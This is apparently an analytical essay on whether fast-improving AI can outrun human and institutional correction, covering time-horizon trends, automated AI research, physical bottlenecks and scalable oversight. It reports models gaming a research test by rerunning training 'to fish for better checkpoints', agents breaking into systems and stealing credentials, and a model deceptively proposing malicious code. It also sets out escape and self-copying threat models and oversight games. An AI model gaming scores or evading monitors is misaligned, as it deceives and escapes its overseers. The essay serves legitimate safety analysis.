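Oversight often works. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, uses up to seven specialised AI reviewers to check each change to its code. Cloudflare says the system has handled tens of thousands of changes, approving clean code and blocking changes with serious faults. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the July attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours, a job that would normally have taken days. Both companies are describing their own tools, but their accounts suggest that human reading speed need not be the limit when people have AI they can trust to read for them.

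The July attack is also a poor guide to how often ordinary agents misbehave. OpenAI had removed protections that its customers' agents have, and it gave the agents impossible tasks and a very long time to work on them. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software its products use, preliminary results showed that the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

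People can also still catch some of the mistakes AI assistants make. Wijk and colleagues found a number of their assistants' mistakes, some only after a while, and expected that they had missed others. They believed that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes and written more useful reports. In one case, the assistants were too lenient for AIs that are supposed to check other AIs. An attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description. The assistant that reviewed the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second assistant suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem.

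The investigators could judge the work better than the machines that did it, an advantage that overseers of a superintelligence would lack. Similarly, OpenAI's staff in June understood what the agents were doing well enough to stop them, and better procedures might have been all they needed. Better procedures would help much less if people could not tell whether the work was good or bad.

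## Could AI progress itself become too fast to correct?

Operators correct errors, but so do safety researchers, standards bodies, courts and legislatures, usually over years. For these groups, how soon a more capable system replaces the last one matters, not how fast either system thinks. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that dealt mainly with narrower systems. They adopted the Act in 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

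### The speed explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect AI progress to accelerate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

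Good's argument had no timetable. Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied one in 1996, in an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. Human engineers were then doubling the speed of computers about every two years. Suppose AI researchers that think as fast as people take over this work, and run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

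2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

In theory, the researchers' speed becomes infinite after four years. The tenth doubling takes 34 hours, and the twentieth takes two minutes, during which they would have to design a new processor, manufacture it and move onto it.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called this a "speed explosion" and distinguished it from Good's intelligence explosion. A speed explosion needs only faster machines of the same ability, while an intelligence explosion needs more able machines, which could arrive at a steady pace. Chalmers thought either could happen alone but that they would work well together, for example if each generation were twice as fast as the last and 10 per cent more intelligent. He accepted that physical limits would stop this growth short of infinity, but saw no reason to think human brains were anywhere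 near those limits. Whether the growth stopped at a thousand or a million times human speed would make little difference to a legislature.

### What stops the series

The trend Yudkowsky extrapolated has already broken, because heat stopped processor clocks from getting much faster. Engineers kept fitting more transistors on each chip, but the extra transistors increase the number of AI systems a company can run more than they increase the speed of any one system.

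The series also applies only if faster thinking speeds up all of the work. But three months of every doubling might go to something that faster thinking can't speed up, such as manufacturing the chips.

| Doublings | Speed | Months elapsed if all the work speeds up | Months elapsed if three months per doubling do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4× | 36 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 8× | 42 | 46 |
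| 5 | 32× | 46.5 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024× | just under 48 | 72 |
| 20 | about a million× | just under 48 | 102 |

With the delay, each doubling takes at least three months, so speed never becomes infinite. It eventually grows about 16-fold a year, which is still much too fast for most institutions.

Each doubling may also need more work than the one before. If it needs one and a half times as much, the intervals are 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, adding up to eight years instead of four. If it needs twice as much, every doubling takes two years and progress doesn't accelerate. If it needs more than twice as much, progress slows. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the two-year doubling of transistors per chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Spread over about 21 doublings, that is roughly 1.15 times as much work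 each time, far below the factor of two that would prevent an explosion. This is only a rough guide, because hiring more researchers is not the same as making each one faster, and later doublings may be harder.

### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, apply the idea to technology in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the research effort available from AI grows about 25-fold. This is because AI models of a given ability get about ten times cheaper to run each year, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run them on.

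Suppose AI research effort catches up with human research effort. Over the next year, human effort grows by 4% and AI effort grows 25-fold, so the total grows about 13-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In that decade, the Manhattan Project starts about three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if those involved had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

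If people sped up along with everything else, the same history would happen faster, but human thought, learning and negotiation are hard to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that the century took its usual hundred years, but everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Even if AI systems never malfunctioned or disobeyed, governments could face new weapons, new ways to seize power and new questions about the rights of digital minds faster than anyone could consider them. AI advisers might help a great deal, but some decisions would arise before trustworthy advisers were available, and people would still have to make up their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend preparing now, for instance by spreading data centres across democratic countries and building AI tools for collective decisions.

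Their case is weakest where it infers faster progress from more research effort. Thirteen times as much thinking won't yield thirteen times as many discoveries if laboratories and trial patients are as scarce as before. They partly account for this, and expect mathematics and computer science to speed up far more than drug development.

### Tenfold in a year

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. METR hires skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success.

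In March 2025, the longest tasks AI models could finish were ones that take a person about an hour. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). METR's latest measurements are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

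By this measure, capability doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The AI Act took about 38 months from proposal to adoption. If the trend held for that long, horizons would grow about 1,500-fold, from a working week to some 30 years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether it will hold, and the result is hard to interpret, but even the old doubling time of seven months would multiply horizons by more than 40 in the same period.

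The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

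A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Most have clear instructions and answers that a program can score. METR also tried some that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The research group Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and train models on the results.

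Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons in real work were growing at METR's rate, they would reach any given level only about 18 months later. Naam argues that they are growing much more slowly, at least at OpenAI between June and October 2026. Four months at one company is limited evidence, but if the pattern continues, institutions have far more time than METR's trend suggests.

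Measuring AI progress is also getting slower, because it depends on knowing how long tasks take people, and the tasks are getting longer. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had to estimate the times for the rest. If the length of tasks AI can complete grows tenfold again, METR will need tasks that take a person about ten working weeks.

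### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI progress becomes an explosion only if its doubling time keeps shrinking because AI does more and more of the research. A constant doubling time is not enough, however short it is. METR looked for signs of an explosion at Anthropic by examining internal data for 11 weeks and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

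The public evidence that AI progress is accelerating comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. That figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders can't check the evidence most relevant to an intelligence explosion.

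In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that the speed-up from AI was less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above twofold.

METR also checked the August report, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, which is about how long horizons take to double at 3.6 months (110 days) per doubling.

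### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, gives a timeline for an intelligence explosion. A fictional company, OpenBrain, fully automates its programming early in 2027 and has a superintelligence by the end of the year. By June, its human researchers wake up each morning to another week's progress. In October, a small committee has to decide whether to slow down based on inconclusive evidence that the company's best system is misaligned.

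AI progress has so far been slower than *AI 2027* forecast, though not by much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75 per cent in July. At 65 per cent, the events forecast for 2027 would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029.

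The forecasters changed their minds after METR's Anthropic assessment. Its figures imply that AI is making research about 1.7 times as fast, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts five months ahead of the scenario. Both comparisons can be right, because models can be less capable than the scenario predicted and still speed up research more than it predicted. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that before 2029 a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. By November, all the forecasters in the group expected this in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI progress.

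A forecast that changes this much in three months can't be precise, and this one now depends heavily on an estimate whose best evidence is secret. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly expected too much.

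### Experiments, chips and a failed test

Faster coding helps research only until other work becomes the bottleneck. One explanation Kwa considered for Anthropic's eightfold rise in code is that AI had made coding at least 23 times faster and researchers had shifted their time to that other work.

Computing power is probably the most important bottleneck, because AI researchers test ideas by training models. If a company has a hundred times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, each gets a hundredth as much computing power for experiments. If experiments take up 40 per cent of a project's time and cannot go any faster, doing the rest of the work instantly would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. Better researchers could reduce this bottleneck by choosing more informative experiments or trying ideas on small models first.

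More chips would help too, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in the computing power used for training to slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought in 2025 that the biggest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as electricity. At the 4.5-fold annual growth they cite, that would take about six years.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models can do such research on their own. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. It compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

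Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 per cent after accounting for how much its method slowed training. It apparently did this by copying techniques it already knew. Fable did not achieve a real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get better scores by chance, which Fable described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both acknowledged in their reasoning that this would inflate the scores.

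Newer models came out before Epoch finished the write-up. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it did not match the original result even though it had probably memorised the paper.

This is good evidence that the models could not replace capable researchers in October 2026. It's weaker evidence that they were worse than a typical researcher, because Epoch compared them with a published success, and people who try to invent a training method often fail too. It also doesn't contradict METR's finding, since AI can double a team's speed while people still choose the direction and check the results.

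That checking slows research. Owen and Bye had to examine every result because they could not trust the models' reports, and a company that did the same could do research only as fast as people could review it. A company in a race would be tempted to check less.

### Would early failures give enough warning?

An optimist can reply that weaker AI systems will fail before dangerous ones appear, and that people will respond as they did after the flash crash of 2010. Five weeks after that crash, American regulators approved a temporary rule for pausing trading in shares of individual large companies. Its replacement started as a pilot in April 2013, almost three years after the crash, and regulators made it permanent only in 2019.

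Whether there is time for such a response depends on how much weaker the failing system is:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(dangerous capability ÷ capability at the first clear warning).

Suppose a system with one eighth of the dangerous time horizon causes an accident that alarms everybody. Three more doublings would reach the dangerous horizon, which would take 21 months at the old rate of seven months per doubling and under 11 months at the current rate. A law that takes two years would come too late in both cases. To leave two years at the current rate, the accident would have to involve a system with about a hundredth of the dangerous horizon, and a system that weak might never do anything alarming.

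The formula is only an illustration, because nobody knows which time horizon would be dangerous, or whether danger depends on time horizons at all. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubt that even fully automated programming corresponds to any finite time horizon.

Governments can move much faster than this in an emergency. In 2008 the US Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's request. But by then banks were failing and the crisis was obvious. Warnings about AI have been easier to dismiss. OpenAI's staff let their hacking test continue after an alert in June 2026, and a sceptic can reasonably call even the attack on Hugging Face unrepresentative of ordinary use. A system good at concealment might produce fewer warnings as it became more dangerous.

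Some people think we can no longer wait for a clearer warning. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, said in November that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz (2026) reports this in *Quickly, There's No Time*, along with the views of many sceptics.

The same acceleration could also help with safety research. If AI doubled the pace of that research, each month of warning would allow two months of safety work at the current pace. Such a speedup seems less likely while AI is best at work that a program can score, because safety researchers often have to decide what to test and whether a reassuring result is genuine. When METR asked models to design evaluations, its staff could not use any of the designs.

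## How far does the physical world slow down a fast mind?

An AI doing research has to wait for its experiments, however fast it thinks. Most other work also involves waiting, such as for cells to grow or ships to cross an ocean. These delays are the strongest objection to premise 1, which claims that a superintelligence would both think and act much faster than people. If its effects on the world arrived at an ordinary pace, people might have time to correct its mistakes.

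### Problems that thought alone cannot solve

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), he argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough data. Somebody has to do experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

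One reply is that a superintelligence could simulate the experiments. Kelly answers that a simulation runs faster than the real process only by leaving something out, and researchers then have to check it against the real process, which happens at its own pace. Leaving things out is sometimes harmless, as when astronomers calculate a century of planetary motion in seconds. They can do this because very little about a planet affects its orbit except its mass, position and velocity, whereas far more of the detail in a cell affects how it behaves.

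Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, gives some support to each side. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million. But AlphaFold could replace new experiments because it had learned from roughly 170,000 shapes that researchers had measured over the previous half-century.

Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery significantly and denies only that it will make discovery instant. This modest claim has held up better than the rest of the essay, in which Kelly found no evidence that AI's abilities were growing exponentially. METR's time-horizon measurements now provide some evidence that they are.

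### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects much more from AI than Kelly does but agrees about the waiting. The "powerful AI" in his best-known essay takes in information and acts 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and runs as millions of copies, according to Riley (2024), in *Techno-optimism as digital eugenics*, a critical reply. Even so, Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

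- Cells, machines and people respond at their own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could not predict them much further ahead.
- Laws, and the need to avoid harming people, rule out many shortcuts.
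- Nobody can break the laws of physics, for example by sending a signal faster than light.

Dario Amodei wrote, "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust." The headline of *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents this as a claim that even a superintelligent AI cannot bypass physical bottlenecks. Amodei's own view is weaker, because he thinks intelligence will get around some of the limits in time, for instance by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals. He predicted that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal pace.

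Some of his readers think he concedes too much. Nobody has put that much thought into removing a bottleneck, so it is hard to be confident that any particular one would remain.

Legal and ethical limits would also slow a dangerous system the least. Amodei points out that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or hurt people, but a misaligned one might. Drug trials take years partly because researchers protect their volunteers, and a system that did not care whether the volunteers lived could work faster.

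His more recent worry is how fast AI itself improves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and that developers must slow down so that work on the risks can keep up. He still thought AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The limits on his list help explain why the cures would take years, but he evidently does not rely on them to hold back the dangers.

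### Amdahl's law for a single mind

Amdahl's law limits how much time a thousand copies of a system can save, and it applies equally to one very fast mind. If a fraction *p* of a job is thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*).

If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, a ten-hour job that is 90 per cent thinking goes only about ten times faster, because the nine hours of thought shrink to 32 seconds but the other hour remains. A job that is half thinking goes about twice as fast.

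| Share of the job that is thinking | Thinking 10× faster | Thinking 1,000× faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1× | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 91× | 100× |
| 99.9% | 9.9× | 500× | 1,000× |

For most jobs, then, it hardly matters whether Critch's figure of ten million or his critics' figure of 100 is closer to the truth. If thinking takes up 90 per cent of a job, speeding it up ten million times makes the whole job 10 times faster, while speeding it up 100 times makes the job 9.2 times faster.

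The law covers only the gain from thinking faster about the same plan, but a better thinker may find a plan that needs less waiting. Suppose a project consists of ten experiments in a row, each with a week of planning and a week of waiting for cells to grow. It takes 20 weeks. If planning took no time, it would take ten. A planner that also chose better experiments might find the answer in four, and so in four weeks. If none of the ten depended on the results of the others, the planner could run them all at once and finish in a week.

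### What each activity has to wait for

Activities differ enormously in how much waiting they involve. The waits below are rough.

| Activity | What a fast mind would wait for | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Patients to recover or develop side effects | Years |
| Manufacturing | Builders to finish a factory, then machines to make the product | Two years or more for a chip factory, about three months for a batch of chips |
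| Laboratory biology | Cells to divide | About a day for human cells, 20 minutes for some bacteria |
| Robots | Motors and loads to move | Seconds to hours |
| Conversation | The other person to listen and answer | Seconds to minutes |
| Writing software | Programs to run their tests | Seconds to hours |
| Hacking | Distant computers to reply | Fractions of a second to minutes |
| Trading | An exchange to match the orders | Thousandths of a second or less |

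Better control software cannot make robots move much faster. The energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so an arm that moved 100 times as fast would need 10,000 times the energy for each movement. If its hand normally took a second to move one metre, the hand would have to accelerate about 4,000 times as fast as a falling object. An AI that took over a factory or a fleet of drones could use them more cleverly, but only at roughly the speed their makers designed them for.

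The objection is much weaker towards the bottom of the table. A trading program or a hacker waits only for other computers, which are also fast. Desktop agents lose time because they work through screens meant for people, but an agent that sends commands directly to a program avoids most of the delay.

Conversation is slow, but a system can hold many conversations at once. With 10,000 telephone lines, it could speak to a million people for ten minutes each, at normal speed, in about 17 hours.

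An AI could also speed up physical work by doing many tasks in parallel. The powerful AI Amodei describes can order materials and direct experiments, so it doesn't need a body if people will act for it. It could earn money from many jobs at once, set up companies and hire contractors who do not know what their work is for. If it had to test a thousand designs, it could send one to each of a thousand laboratories and get all the results in the time one test takes.

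Two obstacles would remain. Extra laboratories don't shorten a series of experiments that each depend on the one before. Anyone the system hires might also ask questions or tell others, which gives people a chance to find out what it is doing.

### Hacking as a test of speed

Long before AI agents, hackers had programs that spread faster than defenders could respond. In January 2003 a 376-byte program called Slammer began to spread between computers that ran Microsoft's database software. David Moore and colleagues calculated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that Slammer reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. But Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, and Slammer could not infect computers whose owners had installed it.

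Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, found a similar pattern in November 2026. Since September it had seen a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers often ran cheap open models in tools that security teams had built to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the agency's blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively, learned from failure at once and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The agents were also "noisy", so defenders could easily detect them. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

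This case is a useful test of what speed adds, because the attackers had become quicker and cheaper but not more inventive. The NCSC warned that an attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Checking for such keys only once a year was a tolerable risk when few attackers were looking. But deleting the key beforehand works as well against a fast attacker as against a slow one. Speed helps an attacker much more against protections that depend on luck or on somebody reacting than against protections already in place.

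The test doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because low cost and persistence also let attackers try many more targets. It is also weak evidence about systems that can find new ways in, as some now can. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), about a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two models, tested with their safeguards against hacking switched off, took over the network in every run that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Running Sol faster would probably not have helped, so the newer models seem to have succeeded more because they were more capable than because they were faster.

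The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A person could intervene in a five-hour attack, but only by acting promptly. In July, OpenAI's staff took 5 hours 34 minutes to begin stopping their tests after an alert. The simulated network had no defenders, cloud systems or real users, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, but it still advises organisations to install security fixes within hours instead of days.

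### Will organisations keep the slow human steps?

Many everyday delays come from people rather than physics. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call it a transformative technology, but they think human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms society. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need for safety.

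Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument the year before in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They observed that organisations adopt AI decades after researchers invent it in fields where mistakes can kill. If a superintelligence had to wait for hospitals and power companies to adopt it, people would have years to discover its faults.

Kapoor and his co-authors treat the bottlenecks as changeable. They ask whether drug trials could be faster, perhaps by doing some testing on computers. That could bring treatments to patients sooner, but trials also detect errors. Some side effects take years to appear, and a faster trial could miss them unless the new methods could predict them well.

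People who fear a loss of control reply that competition will push companies to remove the human steps. Amdahl's law shows why this pressure grows as machines get faster. Suppose the remaining hour of the ten-hour job is a human review. If humans also do the other nine hours of work, a company that skips the review saves only a tenth of the time. Once machines do those nine hours of work in 32 seconds, a company that skips the review finishes more than 100 times faster than a rival that keeps it.

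The reply is convincing where a company can drop a check without asking anyone, as experienced Claude Code users do when they let the agent run without approval. It is weaker where the law requires the check. A drug company cannot skip its trials to keep up with a rival, and it may face ruinous lawsuits if a product harms people. Commercial pressure can change laws too, but usually more slowly than it changes a company's own procedures.

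Laws and habits don't slow down someone who ignores them. For example, an AI agent can break into a hospital's computers even if the hospital hasn't adopted AI. The bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe are therefore better evidence that AI's benefits will come slowly than that its harms will.

They can even make matters worse by slowing the defenders. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that David Chismon of the NCSC thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. An attacker can try a thousand things and lose nothing when 999 fail. A company that lets an AI system change its network automatically risks shutting down its own business, so somebody has to approve the changes.

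Kapoor and colleagues recognise that slow adoption is not enough protection. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

### Harms that could outrun correction

Premise 1 is therefore true of some activities and false of others, and the dangerous cases are those in which a system can do something irreversible without waiting for anything slow. One example is copying secrets. At OpenAI, credentials that the agents had stolen were available to every other agent within 26 minutes. A system might also copy itself. A model with a trillion parameters of one byte each would be a terabyte in size, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry it to another computer in about 13 minutes. Switching off the original would then not stop the copy.

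Physical damage can also be quick when the equipment already exists. Building a power station takes years, but a system that gained access to its controls could damage it in minutes. Nor would the system need to build weapons if it could send a false warning to people who have them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted on a false warning in under a minute.

A plan that required new factories, an army of robots or an unfamiliar technology would give people much more time to respond. Such projects would take months or years even with excellent planning, and somebody would have to supply the land, electricity and materials. If a superintelligence could do harm only in these ways, the argument from speed would be weak.

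The physical world would slow down some stages of a biological attack but not others. Developing a new virus involves slow laboratory work, and an epidemic takes weeks or months to spread around the world. But releasing the virus takes only a moment, and nobody can recall it once it is spreading. People would have to find and stop the project during the laboratory stage, so how much warning they get before the release matters more than how long the whole disaster takes.

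That warning may be hard to recognise, because a laboratory growing a dangerous virus can look much like one developing a vaccine. People could then have months to act and, like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, not know they had a reason to.

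## Could automatic safeguards or speed limits keep a fast system correctable?

If people are too slow to correct a machine, something faster might do it for them. Premise 4 is that no such substitute is reliable enough. The main candidates are AI systems that watch other AI systems, mechanisms that automatically stop or delay dangerous actions, and mathematical proofs that a system will behave safely. Another option is to slow the machine down so that people can correct it themselves.

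### Machines that watch machines

An AI overseer can read as fast as the system it watches can write. Researchers call this approach scalable oversight, and it usually means having a weaker AI that people trust supervise a stronger one that they don't. The overseer is weaker because people would otherwise have to trust a system as capable as the one they are worried about.

Hugging Face's AI alerts and Anthropic's automated code reviewers now catch some errors, but they provide little evidence of how well AI oversight works when the supervised system is much more capable than its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures this by having language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to thwart it.

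- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers (the Guards) discuss which of the six players is secretly killing the others.
- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question and a Guard decides who is right.
- In Backdoor Code, a Houdini hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests, and a Guard inspects the program.
- In Wargames, a Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months. A Guard plays the company's monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

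Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Elo ratings come from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 games in 11. The researchers then rated each model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini, and used the trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general ability were 400 points higher than the Guard's.

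| Game | Overseer's estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The Debate result is hardly better than a coin toss. In the other games, the success rate falls further as the gap widens. These estimates already assume the best use of intermediate overseers to divide the gap into smaller ones.

These figures are a poor guide to the odds of controlling a real superintelligence. The games are simple, the Houdinis were prompted to misbehave, and the success rates depend heavily on the rules. The trends are more informative, and some are encouraging. In every game except Backdoor Code, as models' general ability rose, they gained more skill as Guards than as Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their flaws worked, but they were no better at hiding those flaws.

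The players also took turns, so speed did not affect the results. The games measure the gap in ability, the problem that remains once an AI overseer has closed the gap in speed.

A fast overseer also needs the power to act. A monitor that only alerts people, as OpenAI's did in July, speeds up detection but not the rest of the correction process.

### Who checks the checker?

If one AI system watches another, somebody has to make sure that the watcher is reliable. Giving that job to a third system only moves the problem. The best-known reply is a chain in which people check a system weak enough for them to understand, that system checks a slightly stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each overseer faces a smaller gap in ability, but every check has to work. If ten checks each work 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, all ten work only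 about 60 per cent of the time.

Whether a chain helps depends on how much easier it is to catch a system than to deceive its overseer. In the simplest version of their model, where extra ability helps both sides equally,

chance that a link holds = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((gap − advantage) ÷ 400)).

The gap is how many points more capable the supervised system is than its overseer in that link. The advantage is how many points ahead the overseer would be in the game if the two were equally capable. Suppose the final system is 800 points more capable than the first overseer.

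| Overseer's success rate against an equal | One overseer for the whole gap | Best possible chain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% (extra links do not help) |
| 91% | 9% | 33% (four links) |
| 99% | 50% | 88% (five links) |

The chain is therefore a good reply when checking is much easier than deceiving, but it is no reply when the two are equally hard. Even in the best row, oversight fails about one time in eight.

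Aguirre rejects the whole approach. In a 2025 revision of *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), he imagines a fern whose pleasant fronds lead a first-grader to look after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every step might seem to work, but the company will do what the fern needs only to the extent that its executives, directors and shareholders happen to care about ferns.

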